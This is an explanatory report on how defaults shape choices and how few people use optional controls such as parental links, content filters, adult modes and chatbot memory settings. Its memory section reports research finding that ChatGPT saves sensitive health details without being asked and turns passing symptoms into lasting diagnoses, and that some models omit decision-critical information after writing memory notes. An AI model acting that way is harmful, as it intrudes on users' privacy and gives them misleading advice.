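Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out designs from 55 studies, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. Where people made a yes-or-no choice, an opt-out design increased the share choosing the option by about 27 percentage points on average.

That average does not reliably predict the effect of any one default. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed a negative effect. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices, which Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest may be because people hold stronger views about the environment.

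Another worry is publication bias. If journals prefer studies that find an effect, an average of published results will be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of this, and one of their checks suggested that the literature was missing some large effects. But such checks are less reliable when results vary this much.

The same problem set off a larger dispute about "nudges", which change how options are presented without removing any. Defaults are one kind of nudge. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 440 results on nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that estimates how many weak results are missing, and got a corrected average of 0.04. Szaszi and colleagues got −0.01 using a different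 correction, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

Maier and colleagues' title makes the case against defaults sound stronger than it is. They found evidence against an average effect for nudges that give people information or help them carry out a decision. Defaults belong to their "structure" category, where the evidence was inconclusive. The corrected average effect there was 0.12, with a plausible range of zero to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if structural nudges worked on average as if they did not.

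DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of the problem by obtaining the full records of two "nudge units", teams that test such ideas for governments. Their findings appear in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges increased take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, a statistically reliable effect, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication and to academic studies that were too small.

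Recent work has not settled how effective nudges are overall. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarises an analysis that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses and more than 1,600 studies. The analysis found a small average effect, which became indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias. The statistics blog Data Colada argues that both the original and corrected averages are meaningless because they combine results with too little in common.

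That objection is especially relevant to defaults, since an average that includes leaflets is a poor guide to what happens when a company changes a default. Madrian and Shea's result does not depend on an average. Publication bias could mean that their company was unusual, but it couldn't produce a gap of 49 points between employees hired a year apart. Choi and colleagues, who are sceptical about the long-run benefits, also accept that automatic enrolment greatly increases the share of employees who contribute. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a default can change what a large share of people end up with, but not the use of 27 points as a forecast for a chatbot setting.

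### Smaller effects on final outcomes

A default can change what people are signed up for more than it changes the final outcome. Consent to organ donation is often above 95% in countries with an opt-out system, partly because everyone who does nothing counts as consenting. But a transplant also needs a hospital that can obtain and use the organ.

In *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (2004), Johnson and Goldstein compared countries and found that those with opt-out systems also had higher rates of actual organ donation, even after controlling for other differences. But these countries may differ in ways that are hard to measure. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the evidence, describes the default as one of many factors and recommends investing in the hospital systems that obtain and transplant organs.

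Pension researchers can follow the same people for years. Choi and colleagues studied nine American companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early research did, suggests that these policies increased saving by 2.6% of income. Choi and colleagues' full estimate was 0.6%, which is 77% lower.

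They give four main reasons for the gap:

- Employees who were not automatically enrolled often joined later or increased their contributions, which closed much of the gap.
- Many people opted out of the yearly increases.
- Some left the company before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions.
- When people changed jobs, they withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts.

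The yearly increases also show how an early measurement can mislead. A previous study reported acceptance of about 85%, but for most of the plans it counted employees who had not opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions rose at 21 companies and found that, on average, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Larger samples from the investment company Vanguard show acceptance of around 60%, so the rate depends on the plan. A company could make the same mistake if it turned on a safety setting for everyone and published the share of users who kept it before the setting had inconvenienced anyone.

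People also switch away from a default more readily when it is far from what they want, as the switching rule predicts. Beshears, Guo and colleagues, in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (2023), studied a pension plan that took 12% of employees' income unless they opted out, four times the rate at the company Madrian and Shea studied. A year after joining the company, only 25% of employees had not opted out of that rate.

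## How many parents turn on parental controls?

On the social media apps with known figures, few teenagers have an account linked to a parent's. The share was under 10% on Instagram at the end of 2022, and under 1% on Snapchat and Discord in early 2024. OpenAI has not published a figure for ChatGPT. Far more parents report using parental controls in surveys, partly because the surveys cover any control on any device, while a company counts the users of one tool in one app.

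### What the companies have disclosed

Most of the figures come from the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Big Tech and the Online Child Sexual Exploitation Crisis* (2024), the official record of its hearing on 31 January 2024. After the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin asked the companies in writing how many people used their parental tools.

Snap, which owns Snapchat, gave the fullest answer in *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024): about 200,000 parents used its Family Center, and about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's. Snapchat had about 60 million users aged 13 to 17 worldwide on an average day in 2023, so the number of linked teenagers was about 0.7% of that total. The share of all teenage accounts was probably lower, because not every teenager opens the app every day.

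The American share could be somewhat higher. Snapchat had more than 20 million teenage users in the United States, according to *Written Senate Congressional Testimony of Evan Spiegel* (Spiegel, 2024). Snap did not say where the linked families lived, but even if all 400,000 linked teenagers were American, they would be at most 2% of Snapchat's teenage users there.

On 2 February 2024, 15,000 parents were connected to 15,500 under-18s through the parental tool on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, according to Discord's *Questions for the Record* (2024). The tool was then only about half a year old. Discord offered to give the committee asking the questions its American user numbers only in confidence. NBC News, in *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools to monitor*, puts the number of American under-18s who used Discord each month at about 2.7 million. The connected under-18s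 were therefore at most 0.6% of that group, and less if some lived abroad.

Far more teenagers on Discord changed their own settings than had a parent link an account. Discord reported that about 278,000 American under-18s changed at least one default privacy setting in 2023, 18 times the number with a linked parent. That is about 10% of Discord's monthly American users under 18, but the share of all who used it that year would be lower, because more people use the service over a year than in any one month. Discord did not say how many of them made their settings stricter.

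Senators asked Meta how many people used its supervision tools, but Meta did not give a number. Meta (2024) instead gave a retention rate, saying that over 90% of the American parents and teenagers who chose supervision on Instagram or Facebook still had it 30 days later. Meta also disclosed that under-18s held about 6% of Instagram's daily active accounts in the US, but not how many accounts that was.

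TikTok (2024) declined to give usage figures for its parental control tool, Family Pairing, saying it was a privately held company. NBC News reported that X had no parental tools.

The Instagram figure comes from *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them*, which The Washington Post published in the week of the hearing. ITP Live's *New Report Finds the Majority of Parents Aren’t Doing THIS* (2024) quotes the article's main finding that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had enabled parental supervision by the end of 2022. Among those who had, only a single-digit percentage of parents had changed any of the teenager's settings. Multiplying the two shares gives fewer than 1 in 100 teenagers on Instagram whose parent had used supervision to change a setting.

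The Washington Post relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, so its figure is less reliable than a company's written answer to the Senate. "Under 10%" is also only an upper limit, so the true share could have been 9% or 1%. However, the Post also reported that Meta's child safety experts had long warned against relying on parental controls because families seldom used them.

The public evidence on parental controls for Meta's virtual reality headsets doesn't include a usage figure. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who gave evidence to the Senate as a whistleblower in 2025, wrote in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that Meta's own data showed that people in virtual reality "overwhelmingly don't use parental supervision tools". The details are in a separate sworn declaration. A Meta spokesperson has called the whistleblowers' account a "false narrative".

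| Tool | Date | Linked teenagers | Compared with | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram supervision | End of 2022 | Not published | Teenagers on Instagram | Under 10% | The Washington Post |
| Snapchat Family Center | February 2024 | About 400,000 | 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17 worldwide | About 0.7% | Snap |
| Discord Family Center | February 2024 | 15,500 | 2.7 million monthly US users under 18 | At most 0.6% | Discord; NBC News for the 2.7 million |
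| TikTok Family Pairing | March 2024 | Not published | Not published | Unknown | TikTok |
| Meta virtual reality supervision | Written answers after a 2025 hearing | Not published | Not published | Very low, by one insider's account | Sattizahn |

All the percentages in the table are from before OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025. The Instagram figure also predates Teen Accounts, which gave parents of younger teenagers a new reason to set up supervision.

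### Why Meta's doubling settles little

In May 2026 Meta said that the number of American teenagers enrolled in supervision on Instagram had more than doubled in a year (Mathur, 2026, *Meta gives parents more visibility into teens’ Instagram algorithms*). Meta did not publish the number for either year.

Meta's statement that supervision doubled doesn't show how many teenagers have it. Doubling would bring the share of American teenagers on Instagram with supervision to 4% if it was 2% in 2025, or to 40% if it was 20%. The Post's ceiling of 10% can't settle what the starting share was because it describes 2022, more than two years before the doubling began.

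It is also unclear why the number rose. *Updated guide to parental controls*, from technosapiens, explains that parents must set up supervision before they can let a 13- to 15-year-old loosen the Teen Account restrictions. Some families may therefore have enrolled because a teenager wanted fewer restrictions. Meta says that 97% of this age group have kept the restrictions, which suggests that few teenagers were enrolled for this reason. But if only 3% had supervision to begin with, another 3% would double that share.

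Future counts may be even harder to compare with the old ones. Mathur reports that a parent can now send a single invitation to supervise a teenager on Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Meta Horizon. A parent who mainly wants to supervise headset use could also be counted in Instagram's total.

### The missing figure for ChatGPT

OpenAI had published no count of linked accounts by August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, and it does not appear to have published one since. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media at the launch, the specialists Torney and Radesky said that outsiders still needed to know, among other things, how many parents and teenagers had signed up for linked accounts.

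Notes on an April 2026 session, published by the European online safety initiative Better Internet for Kids (2026), come closest to giving a figure. They describe "good engagement from families" with OpenAI's controls and add that the company wanted more. "Good engagement" could describe 1% of families or 30%, or it could mean that the few families who had linked their accounts used the controls often.

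Snapchat's Family Center lets parents decide whether a teenager can talk to My AI, the app's chatbot, according to NBC News. Only linked parents can use this setting, so in early 2024 at most about 0.7% of Snapchat's daily teenage users had a parent who turned the chatbot off. Parents can see what a teenager asks Meta AI through Instagram supervision, but how many have this access is unknown because Meta has not published the base number.

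Parents of ChatGPT users may behave differently. Some may worry more about a chatbot than about messages between friends, and alerts about self-harm may be a stronger reason to link accounts than a weekly summary of contacts. Others may think of ChatGPT as a homework tool and see no need to supervise it.

Common Sense Media's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, in which 77% of teenagers had used an AI chatbot in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Among 1,000 teenagers, if the parents of the 470 weekly users linked accounts at Snapchat's rate, about three of the 470 would have a linked parent. At Instagram's 2022 rate, fewer than 47 would. These figures illustrate what low uptake would mean and are not estimates for ChatGPT.

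ChatGPT can alert parents to a teenager's distress only if a parent is linked to the teenager's account, so low uptake would limit how many families the alerts reach. If 1% of teenagers had a linked parent, the alerts would reach at most 1% of families, however well the software detected distress.

Calculating uptake from a count of linked accounts would also require knowing how many teenagers use ChatGPT. Torney and Radesky note that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well it detects teenagers who use ChatGPT while logged out or who gave a false age. If OpenAI counted only the teenagers it had identified, uptake would look higher than it is. Younger children complicate the count further. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but Common Sense Media found that 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one.

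### Why surveys give higher figures

Parents report using controls much more often than the companies' counts suggest. In a national poll of parents whose children were in elementary or middle school and used social media, one in six used no parental controls, which implies that about five in six used at least one (Mostafavi, *A third of children ages 7-9 use social media apps*).

In the 2023 American Family Survey, 40% of parents with children aged 10 to 18 worried at least sometimes about what their children saw online, according to Church News (2023). But one of the survey's researchers said parents were not actively using some of the existing controls.

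Much of the gap can arise even if everyone answers accurately. Suppose 1,000 families each have one teenager, and all the teenagers use the same five apps. Of the 500 parents who use some kind of control, 400 rely on the controls built into the phone, and the other 100 each link to their teenager on one app, with 20 parents on each app. A survey would correctly find that 50% of parents use parental controls, while each app would report that 2% of its teenagers have a linked parent.

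Age widens the gap further, because the poll that Mostafavi describes covered younger children, while Snap and Discord counted teenagers, whose parents tend to supervise them less. Wording also matters, because a parent who has set a bedtime rule or checks the phone by hand may answer yes to a broad question about controls, though no company's usage data would record either.

Some parents probably exaggerate, since children consistently report less supervision than their parents do. But no survey here checked parents' answers about one app's tool against the company's records, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from exaggeration and how much from asking a different question.

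The companies' counts also miss some children. Sattizahn describes children who use a headset or an account that belongs to someone older, and children who lie about their age. The published share leaves out both groups, because they are counted neither among the linked teenagers nor in the total used to calculate the share. Paredes (2026), in *Instagram Instants, Age Verification Doesn't Work, and More 3-Year-Olds Have iPads*, cites a British survey by the group Internet Matters in which 26% of parents had let their children get around age checks to use certain apps.

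A company's count is more relevant than a survey for judging a chatbot's parental controls. A parent who has set up a filter on the family tablet uses parental controls, but won't receive ChatGPT's alerts. Surveys are better for finding out whether teenagers without a linked account have any supervision. Many of the 99% of Snapchat's teenagers without a linked parent may well have had limits on their phones.

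### Which families use them

Parents are most likely to use controls while their children are young. Paredes summarises a 2026 report by the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group, which found that content filter use peaks at age 4 and then declines steadily. By 17, the most common control is location tracking. More parents require a password for purchases than use a content filter. Paredes writes for BrightCanary, which offers child monitoring and so has an interest in the finding that most children have little oversight.

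The kind of control also changes with the child's age. Stephen Balkam, the head of the Family Online Safety Institute, told Fortune (2025) that families typically move from controls on the device to tools inside each app around the start of high school. Many of those tools let teenagers themselves block or report people, stay private or keep track of time.

Parents use content filters most at an age when few children can type a question, and filter use is already falling by the time chatbot use rises sharply. Common Sense Media found that 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot. Thirteen is also the age when children can officially open an account on the most popular chatbots and a parent can link to it, just as many families are starting to let teenagers manage their own settings.

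### What stops the rest

Parents who do not use parental controls most often say they trust their children to make good decisions. In a survey by Ipsos (2023), 60% of these parents gave this reason, 29% were unaware of the tools, and 13% thought them ineffective. The percentages add up to more than 100%, so some parents gave more than one reason.

If those answers are accurate, telling parents that the controls exist would inform fewer than a third of the non-users, and some of them would still decline to use the controls. But a parent who has never looked for the setting could also easily answer "I trust my child." In the studies of social media users described earlier, people often wanted to change settings once someone showed them where to find them, and parents might too.

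Trusting a teenager is a better reason to go without a content filter than to go without alerts, because a teenager who makes sensible decisions can still become depressed or suicidal and may hide it well. A parent who sees all the controls as a way to stop bad behaviour could miss this difference. OpenAI offers the alerts and the restrictions through the same link, so a parent who dislikes policing a teenager's chats may also go without the alerts.

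Many parents talk to their children instead. Pew Research Center found that the vast majority of American parents discuss social media with their teenager. Balkam's institute encourages parents of older children to act as "co-pilots" rather than hovering over them. Parents can both talk to their children and use controls, but those who have had the conversation may feel they have done enough.

Time is another obstacle. In the poll described by Mostafavi, two in five parents said that monitoring their children's apps took too long. Each company has its own tool, and a parent generally needs an account with that company to use it. For example, parents need an Instagram account to supervise a teenager there, and a ChatGPT account to manage a teenager's ChatGPT settings. The teenager also has to agree to link the accounts. A parent whose teenager uses five apps may have to go through this process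 for each one, learn its menus and keep up as the company changes them.

Meta told the Senate that supervising many apps can be hard for parents. It supports a law that would require app stores to get a parent's approval whenever a teenager under 16 downloads an app, which would let parents make these decisions in one place. The proposal would also shift some of the work from Meta to Apple and Google, which run the main app stores. Approving a download gives parents much less control than choosing how an app behaves. A parent who approves ChatGPT for homework has not decided whether it should remember conversations or be available at midnight.

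Parents may also want restrictions without wanting to enforce them themselves. Daily Citizen's *Many Parents Still Fail to Monitor Their Kids’ Online Activity, Survey Shows* reports that adults in a later American Family Survey overwhelmingly supported government limits on minors' access to social media and pornography, while many parents remained hesitant to monitor their own children. The outlet belongs to Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian organisation that campaigns on these issues. Parents can hold both attitudes because a law or a default applies to every teenager, whereas a parent who turns on a control has to defend the decision at home, often to a teenager whose friends have no such limits.

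## How many people change content filters and safe search?

Few people appear to turn on optional content filters. In 2017, about 1.5% of YouTube's daily views came from people who had its filter on. In a more recent British survey, about a quarter of people said they had ever used any content control on social media. Neither figure is for an AI product. OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's proposed adult mode by September 2026, so there is no usage figure for it.

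People are more likely to change a filter if they notice it. A search engine doesn't list the results it leaves out, so a user may never learn that there is a filter to change. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user sees the refusal and has a reason to look for a setting. Low use of search and video filters therefore doesn't mean that people would leave a chatbot's filter unchanged.

### What the filters do

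Google's SafeSearch has three levels. "Filter" blocks explicit results, "Blur" obscures explicit images but not explicit text, and "Off" does neither. According to Google, people start on Filter if its systems indicate that they may be under 18, and on Blur otherwise.

YouTube's Restricted Mode is either on or off. It hides videos on mature subjects, including some that contain swearing or violence and some that discuss addiction or eating disorders.

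Instagram's filter applies to posts and accounts that the app recommends. Instagram's *Updates to the Sensitive Content Control* lists three levels, "More", "Standard" and "Less", with Standard as the default. Teenagers could choose only Standard or Less in 2024, and new users under 16 started on Less, according to Meta's *Limiting your Child's Exposure to Potentially Sensitive Content* (2024). Instagram does not appear to have published the share of people who have changed their level.

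Content filters are sometimes set by someone other than the person using the service. A school can turn on Restricted Mode for its pupils. Some AI companies let developers who build apps on their models decide how strictly to filter sexual or violent material, and that choice applies to everyone who uses the app. The number of developers who loosened such a filter would be a poor guide to how many people it affects, because an app may have anywhere from ten users to ten million.

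### Public usage figures

YouTube has said that people with Restricted Mode on accounted for about 1.5% of its daily views. It gave the figure while apologising after users noticed in March 2017 that the mode was hiding some LGBTQ videos, and said the feature was not working as it should. Restricted Mode was off by default, according to The Fader's *YouTube Has Issued A Statement Following Complaints Over Hidden LGBTQ Videos* (2017). It had existed since 2010, but one YouTuber said some users were only starting to realise how much it affected.

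That figure is a share of views, so the share of users could be different. If people with Restricted Mode on watched half as many videos as everyone else, they would make up about 3% of users. YouTube built the mode partly for schools and similar institutions, where one administrator can turn it on for hundreds of people, so the share of users who had chosen it for themselves was probably lower than the share who had it on.

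Google has since made a milder filter, Blur, the default. In February 2023, the company announced that Blur would become the starting level for everyone who did not already have the stricter filter on (9to5Google, 2023). *Google Search is now blurring explicit images for everyone* (9to5Google, 2023) reported that the change had reached all users by August. A count of people with Blur on would now mostly include people who never changed the setting. Blur also leaves the images in the results, so adults who want to see them have less reason to change the setting than if Google had removed them.

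*Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 26% of people had ever used a content control, a broad category that includes blocking an account and muting a word. Almost half of social media users knew about these controls but had never used them. Of that group, 66% said they didn't need any, 26% had no time, 14% found them too complex and 10% couldn't find them. As with parental controls, neither ignorance nor difficulty was the most common reason.

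Many people who use content controls notice little difference. Greenberg, in *Do Social Media Content Controls Make A Difference?*, reports an Ofcom survey in which 38% of users said their experience had improved, while almost half said it had not changed. Where people saw no change, some controls may have failed, and others may have removed posts that the person would have scrolled past anyway.

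### Ofcom's experiments with adults

Ofcom and the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests policies through experiments, built a mock social media site called WeConnect. They used it to find out how many people would use a filter if a company presented it differently, which surveys can't show.

*How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, with 3,500 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five sign-up screens, which offered a choice between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". Each person then browsed 24 posts. Twelve of these contained hate, violence or misinformation for people who had chosen all content, and two did for those who had chosen reduced content. The researchers later recruited another 700 people and showed them all a sixth screen,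 with "Reduced sensitive content" preselected.

| Sign-up screen | Share choosing "Reduced sensitive content" |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing preselected | 24% |
| "All content types" preselected | 15% |
| Nothing preselected, with examples of sensitive content on the screen | 29% |
| Short tutorial that people had to complete | 27% |
| Short tutorial that people could skip | 25% |
| "Reduced sensitive content" preselected (the later 700 people) | 42% |

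Results under the two defaults differed by 27 percentage points. Part of that gap could come from differences between the groups, because the researchers did not randomly assign the later 700 people alongside the others. The 9-point drop from 24% to 15% is firmer evidence, because they assigned people to those groups at random.

When the filter was preselected, 58% of people turned it off before seeing any posts, while only 15% turned it on when it started off. This fits the results of the active choice, where no option was preselected and 76% chose to see everything. The default changed many people's choices, but most still rejected the filter when they could turn it off with one click on the same screen.

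Showing people examples of sensitive content raised the share choosing the filter by 5 percentage points. The examples apparently drew attention to the issue rather than teaching people anything, since those who had seen them were no better at identifying sensitive posts afterwards. On the screen with nothing preselected, the same examples were behind a "Learn more" link, which only five people clicked. Neither tutorial had a statistically significant effect on the initial choice, and 73% of those who could skip the tutorial did so.

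After browsing, everyone could change their choice with one click, and 88% kept it. People who had "All content types" preselected didn't switch more often than others, though the researchers had expected them to. Across the five random groups, 320 people turned the filter on and 111 turned it off, which raised the share with the filter from about 24% to 30%. People most often turned it on because they had seen something upsetting (43%) and turned it off because they were curious about what would change (65%).

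Ofcom suggests that many people had weak preferences, or that neither option matched what they wanted. It also warns that the mock site lacked the more harmful and personal material found in real feeds, and considers the differences between screens more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Reminding people that the filter exists

A second trial, also in Ofcom's 2024 paper, tested pop-up prompts on people who were already browsing. All 3,602 adults in the trial started with the filter off. Of those who saw no prompt, 4% opened the content settings and 2% finished with the filter on.

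One version of the prompt emphasised the user's control over the feed, and 17% of those who saw it checked their settings. The other told people that checking and updating the settings took only two steps, and 23% checked. Timing made less difference, with 18% checking when the prompt appeared near the start and 21% when it appeared after they had disliked a sensitive post. With the best combination of wording and timing, 25% checked.

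Far fewer people turned the filter on than opened the settings. Between 7% and 13% finished with it on, depending on the type of prompt. In a questionnaire afterwards, 49% of all participants said they were usually comfortable with a reduced-sensitivity feed, and 39% said they were usually comfortable seeing everything. So most people who might have preferred the filter never turned it on, even though doing so took only two steps in the test. Many did not register the offer, since only 33% to 45% remembered the prompt.

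These rates are probably higher than a real site would get. Before the trial, participants had to practise liking, disliking and reposting, which made them more active than people in the first trial. Each person also saw only one prompt, while someone using several apps may see many and start dismissing them automatically.

Making a tool easier to reach does not necessarily get more people to use it. Ofcom's *User empowerment and content control tools* (2025) describes another mock feed, in which a more accessible "Hide Post" button led people to hide more posts but did not increase the number of people who hid any. People also blocked and reported less, until the researchers added follow-up prompts and told them what hiding a post had done.

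### Teenagers and preselected filters

Ofcom's *Testing user controls with children* (2025) describes a similar trial in which 2,403 British children aged 13 to 17 signed up to a mock video app called VidScroll and chose whether it should recommend harmful content.

| Sign-up screen | Share choosing "Don't recommend harmful content" |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing preselected | 51% |
| Nothing preselected, options in reverse order | 54% |
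| Filter preselected, options in reverse order | 69% |
| The same, plus a message that the content would still be available elsewhere on the app | 63% |

The default added 15 points between the two screens with the same order. The message seems to have reduced that gain by 6 points, though the evidence for that drop is weak. Most of the drop was among boys, whose share fell from 68% to 55%, while the girls' share barely changed. Being reassured that the material was still there may have made some boys more interested in it.

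The teenagers and adults were studied under different conditions, so the results don't show that teenagers like filters twice as much as adults do. The children's screen used the word "harmful", while the adults' screen used "sensitive". For the children, a parent had also just agreed to the study and handed over the device. One child said their mother allowed social media only with the safe settings on.

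Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025) reports that 56% of the children who rejected the filter wanted to see what was on the platform, 41% knew they could change the setting later, and 32% didn't want to miss what their friends might see. One wrote that the filter was "for babies". Among children who saw the screen without the message and kept the preselected filter, only 14% said they kept it because it was preselected. People may not recognise a default's influence on them, so 14% is probably an underestimate.

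Fewer teenagers use such filters on the apps they already have. In the same study, 42% said they had ever changed a setting to alter what they saw on social media, and 39% of those had used one that restricts the content of their feed. This means about one in six of all the children had used such a setting, compared with more than half who chose the filter when asked on VidScroll.

### Settings that block nothing the user wants

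People gave up protective defaults much less often in a trial where the settings didn't interfere with what they were doing. Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,201 adults and 5,717 children aged 13 to 17. The settings limited location sharing, suggestions of new contacts and messages from strangers, and all started at their most protective level. A pop-up invited people to review the settings, and about three-quarters did. Of those, 92% kept every default, with no difference between adults and children. Warnings and extra confirmation steps had no detectable effect, but so few people changed anything that the trial could easily have missed a small one.

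The mock site had no messaging, so blocking messages from strangers didn't stop anyone from having a conversation. In the earlier trials, the filter would have removed posts that some people wanted to see, and 31% of children and 58% of adults rejected it. The trials also differed in other ways. For example, participants had to make the filter choice at sign-up, while the later settings appeared partway through browsing. The comparison supports the idea that people act when a setting blocks something they want, but doesn't prove it.

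A filter can also block too much for people who would welcome some filtering. In Ofcom's qualitative research, participants wanted finer choices and worried about bias in what platforms filtered. Some wanted to see hateful posts about their own community to know what others were saying or to support the people under attack.

People appear more likely to reduce sensitive content when they can make more detailed choices. Ofcom's *Unlocking choice* (2025) reports a trial with more than 3,650 adults in which over 70% did so when they had these choices. Changes to the wording had no effect. The 70% is not directly comparable with the 24% who chose the all-or-nothing filter in the first trial, because people with detailed choices can reduce one kind of content and leave the rest alone.

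### Adult modes in AI chatbots

Adults can make ChatGPT more cautious by turning on "Reduce sensitive content". OpenAI does not appear to have published how many do. By contrast, an adult mode would block erotic material until an adult chose to allow it.

OpenAI had signalled that it might allow erotic content in ChatGPT if it could verify users' ages and keep minors out. After months of delays, the project had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper. ChatGPT's existing restrictions still applied.

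Ofcom's trials give some reason to expect that people will treat a stricter filter and an adult mode differently. An adult who has never received a disturbing answer has little reason to look for a stricter filter, while someone whose request ChatGPT has just refused knows what they would gain from an adult mode. In the prompt trial, people who said they were more willing to take risks with social media content were also more likely to check their settings. Ofcom suggests that they may have worried about missing content, though they may just have liked exploring the site.

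An adult mode could still have few users. Some people would not want erotic material, and others might want it but refuse to show a company their face or ID. Those who refuse might use a less restrictive chatbot instead, and they would then appear in ChatGPT's figures as people who left the filter on.

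## How many people change memory and training-data settings?

No AI company appears to have published the share of its users who turn off memory or opt out of training on their chats. Surveys and interviews suggest that few people do either, and that deleting chats is more common. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* surveyed Americans who use chatbots for emotional support. Among those asked about the training opt-out, 14% had used it, while 46% of those asked about deletion had deleted a conversation.

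### What each switch does

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory. Saved memories are notes that ChatGPT keeps until the user deletes them, such as "the user is vegetarian." ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, and what it takes from them can change over time. In June 2026 OpenAI began releasing a system that combines information from many conversations, which it announced in *Dreaming*.

| Action in ChatGPT | What it does | What it leaves in place |
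| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn off "Reference saved memories" | Stops ChatGPT from using saved memories or past chats | The saved memories themselves |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Stops ChatGPT from using past chats; OpenAI deletes what it had remembered from them within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Delete a saved memory | Removes the note, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | The chat it came from |
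| Delete a chat | Removes the chat | Saved memories made from it |
| Start a temporary chat | Creates no new memories | Use of existing memories, unless the user first selects "Unpersonalized" |
| Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Refuses training on chats and saved memories | Memory |

Most of these details come from OpenAI's memory FAQ and its *How does Reference saved memories work?*. AI Toolbox's *How to manage ChatGPT memory* (2026) explains temporary chats and notes that some memory switches may be missing, depending on the user's plan, region and platform.

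Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she is pregnant, later has a miscarriage, and wants ChatGPT to stop bringing up the pregnancy. If she turns off saved memories, ChatGPT stops using the saved memory of her pregnancy but doesn't delete it. Deleting the chat doesn't delete that memory either. To remove the information completely, she has to delete the saved memory, the chats, and any stored file or connected app that mentions the pregnancy.

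Memory and training have separate settings, so turning off one does not turn off the other. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may train on saved memories as well as chats if "Improve the model for everyone" is on.

### Why these settings affect safety

Memory can change the advice a chatbot gives. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes a test of five models in chats about everyday tasks, such as organising a garage. In some versions, the user made a passing remark related to anxiety, numbers or forms. The model then wrote its own memory notes and answered a later question. Four models recorded the remark in at least 99% of cases, and the fifth in 78%.

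Google's Gemini left out information critical to the user's decision 14 percentage points more often with these notes than with no earlier chat. Most of that increase came from having an earlier chat, because a version without the remark raised Gemini's omissions from 16% to 27%. The remark itself clearly mattered only for DeepSeek, where it added 8 points. Memory can also make advice safer, for instance if the chatbot remembers an allergy, so neither on nor off is the safer setting for everyone.

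Deleting conversations can protect people from someone close to them. One participant in the emotional support survey pointed out that victims of domestic violence may need to find help and delete the conversation before a partner searches the device. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) describe a participant who shared an account with a partner and learned about the partner's health from the chatbot. Six of the nine people they interviewed in states that ban abortion avoided asking chatbots about it because of the legal risk.

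A model trained on users' chats may memorise something private and later reveal it to a stranger. But Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) says that users' chats also help the company detect scams and abuse. A person who opts out of training may therefore reduce their own risk but contribute a little less to protecting others.

### Most memories are automatic

Users requested few of the memories that researchers have examined. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data that 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had exported and donated. The data contained 2,050 memory updates, and the researchers searched the user's message before each one for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 of the messages (4%) contained such a request. ChatGPT made the other 96% of updates without a request.

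Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result from a larger group, 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings, and still classified over 95% of memory entries as automatic. Both methods would miss unusually phrased requests, but it would take a large number of them to change the result. The donated chats in the larger study end in February 2026, before OpenAI introduced its new memory system.

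Zaman and Hoque think these findings don't match OpenAI's description of memory as something the user controls. Dash and colleagues are more careful, noting that OpenAI's documentation also says ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, so automatic saving by itself is consistent with the policy.

OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks, but Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants. About half of all the memories described something psychological, such as a fear of failure. Most of the memories (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had said. But Zaman and Hoque found that in health conversations, ChatGPT tended to turn temporary symptoms into lasting diagnoses. A person who once asked about a bad week of sleep could then get advice suited to someone with chronic insomnia.

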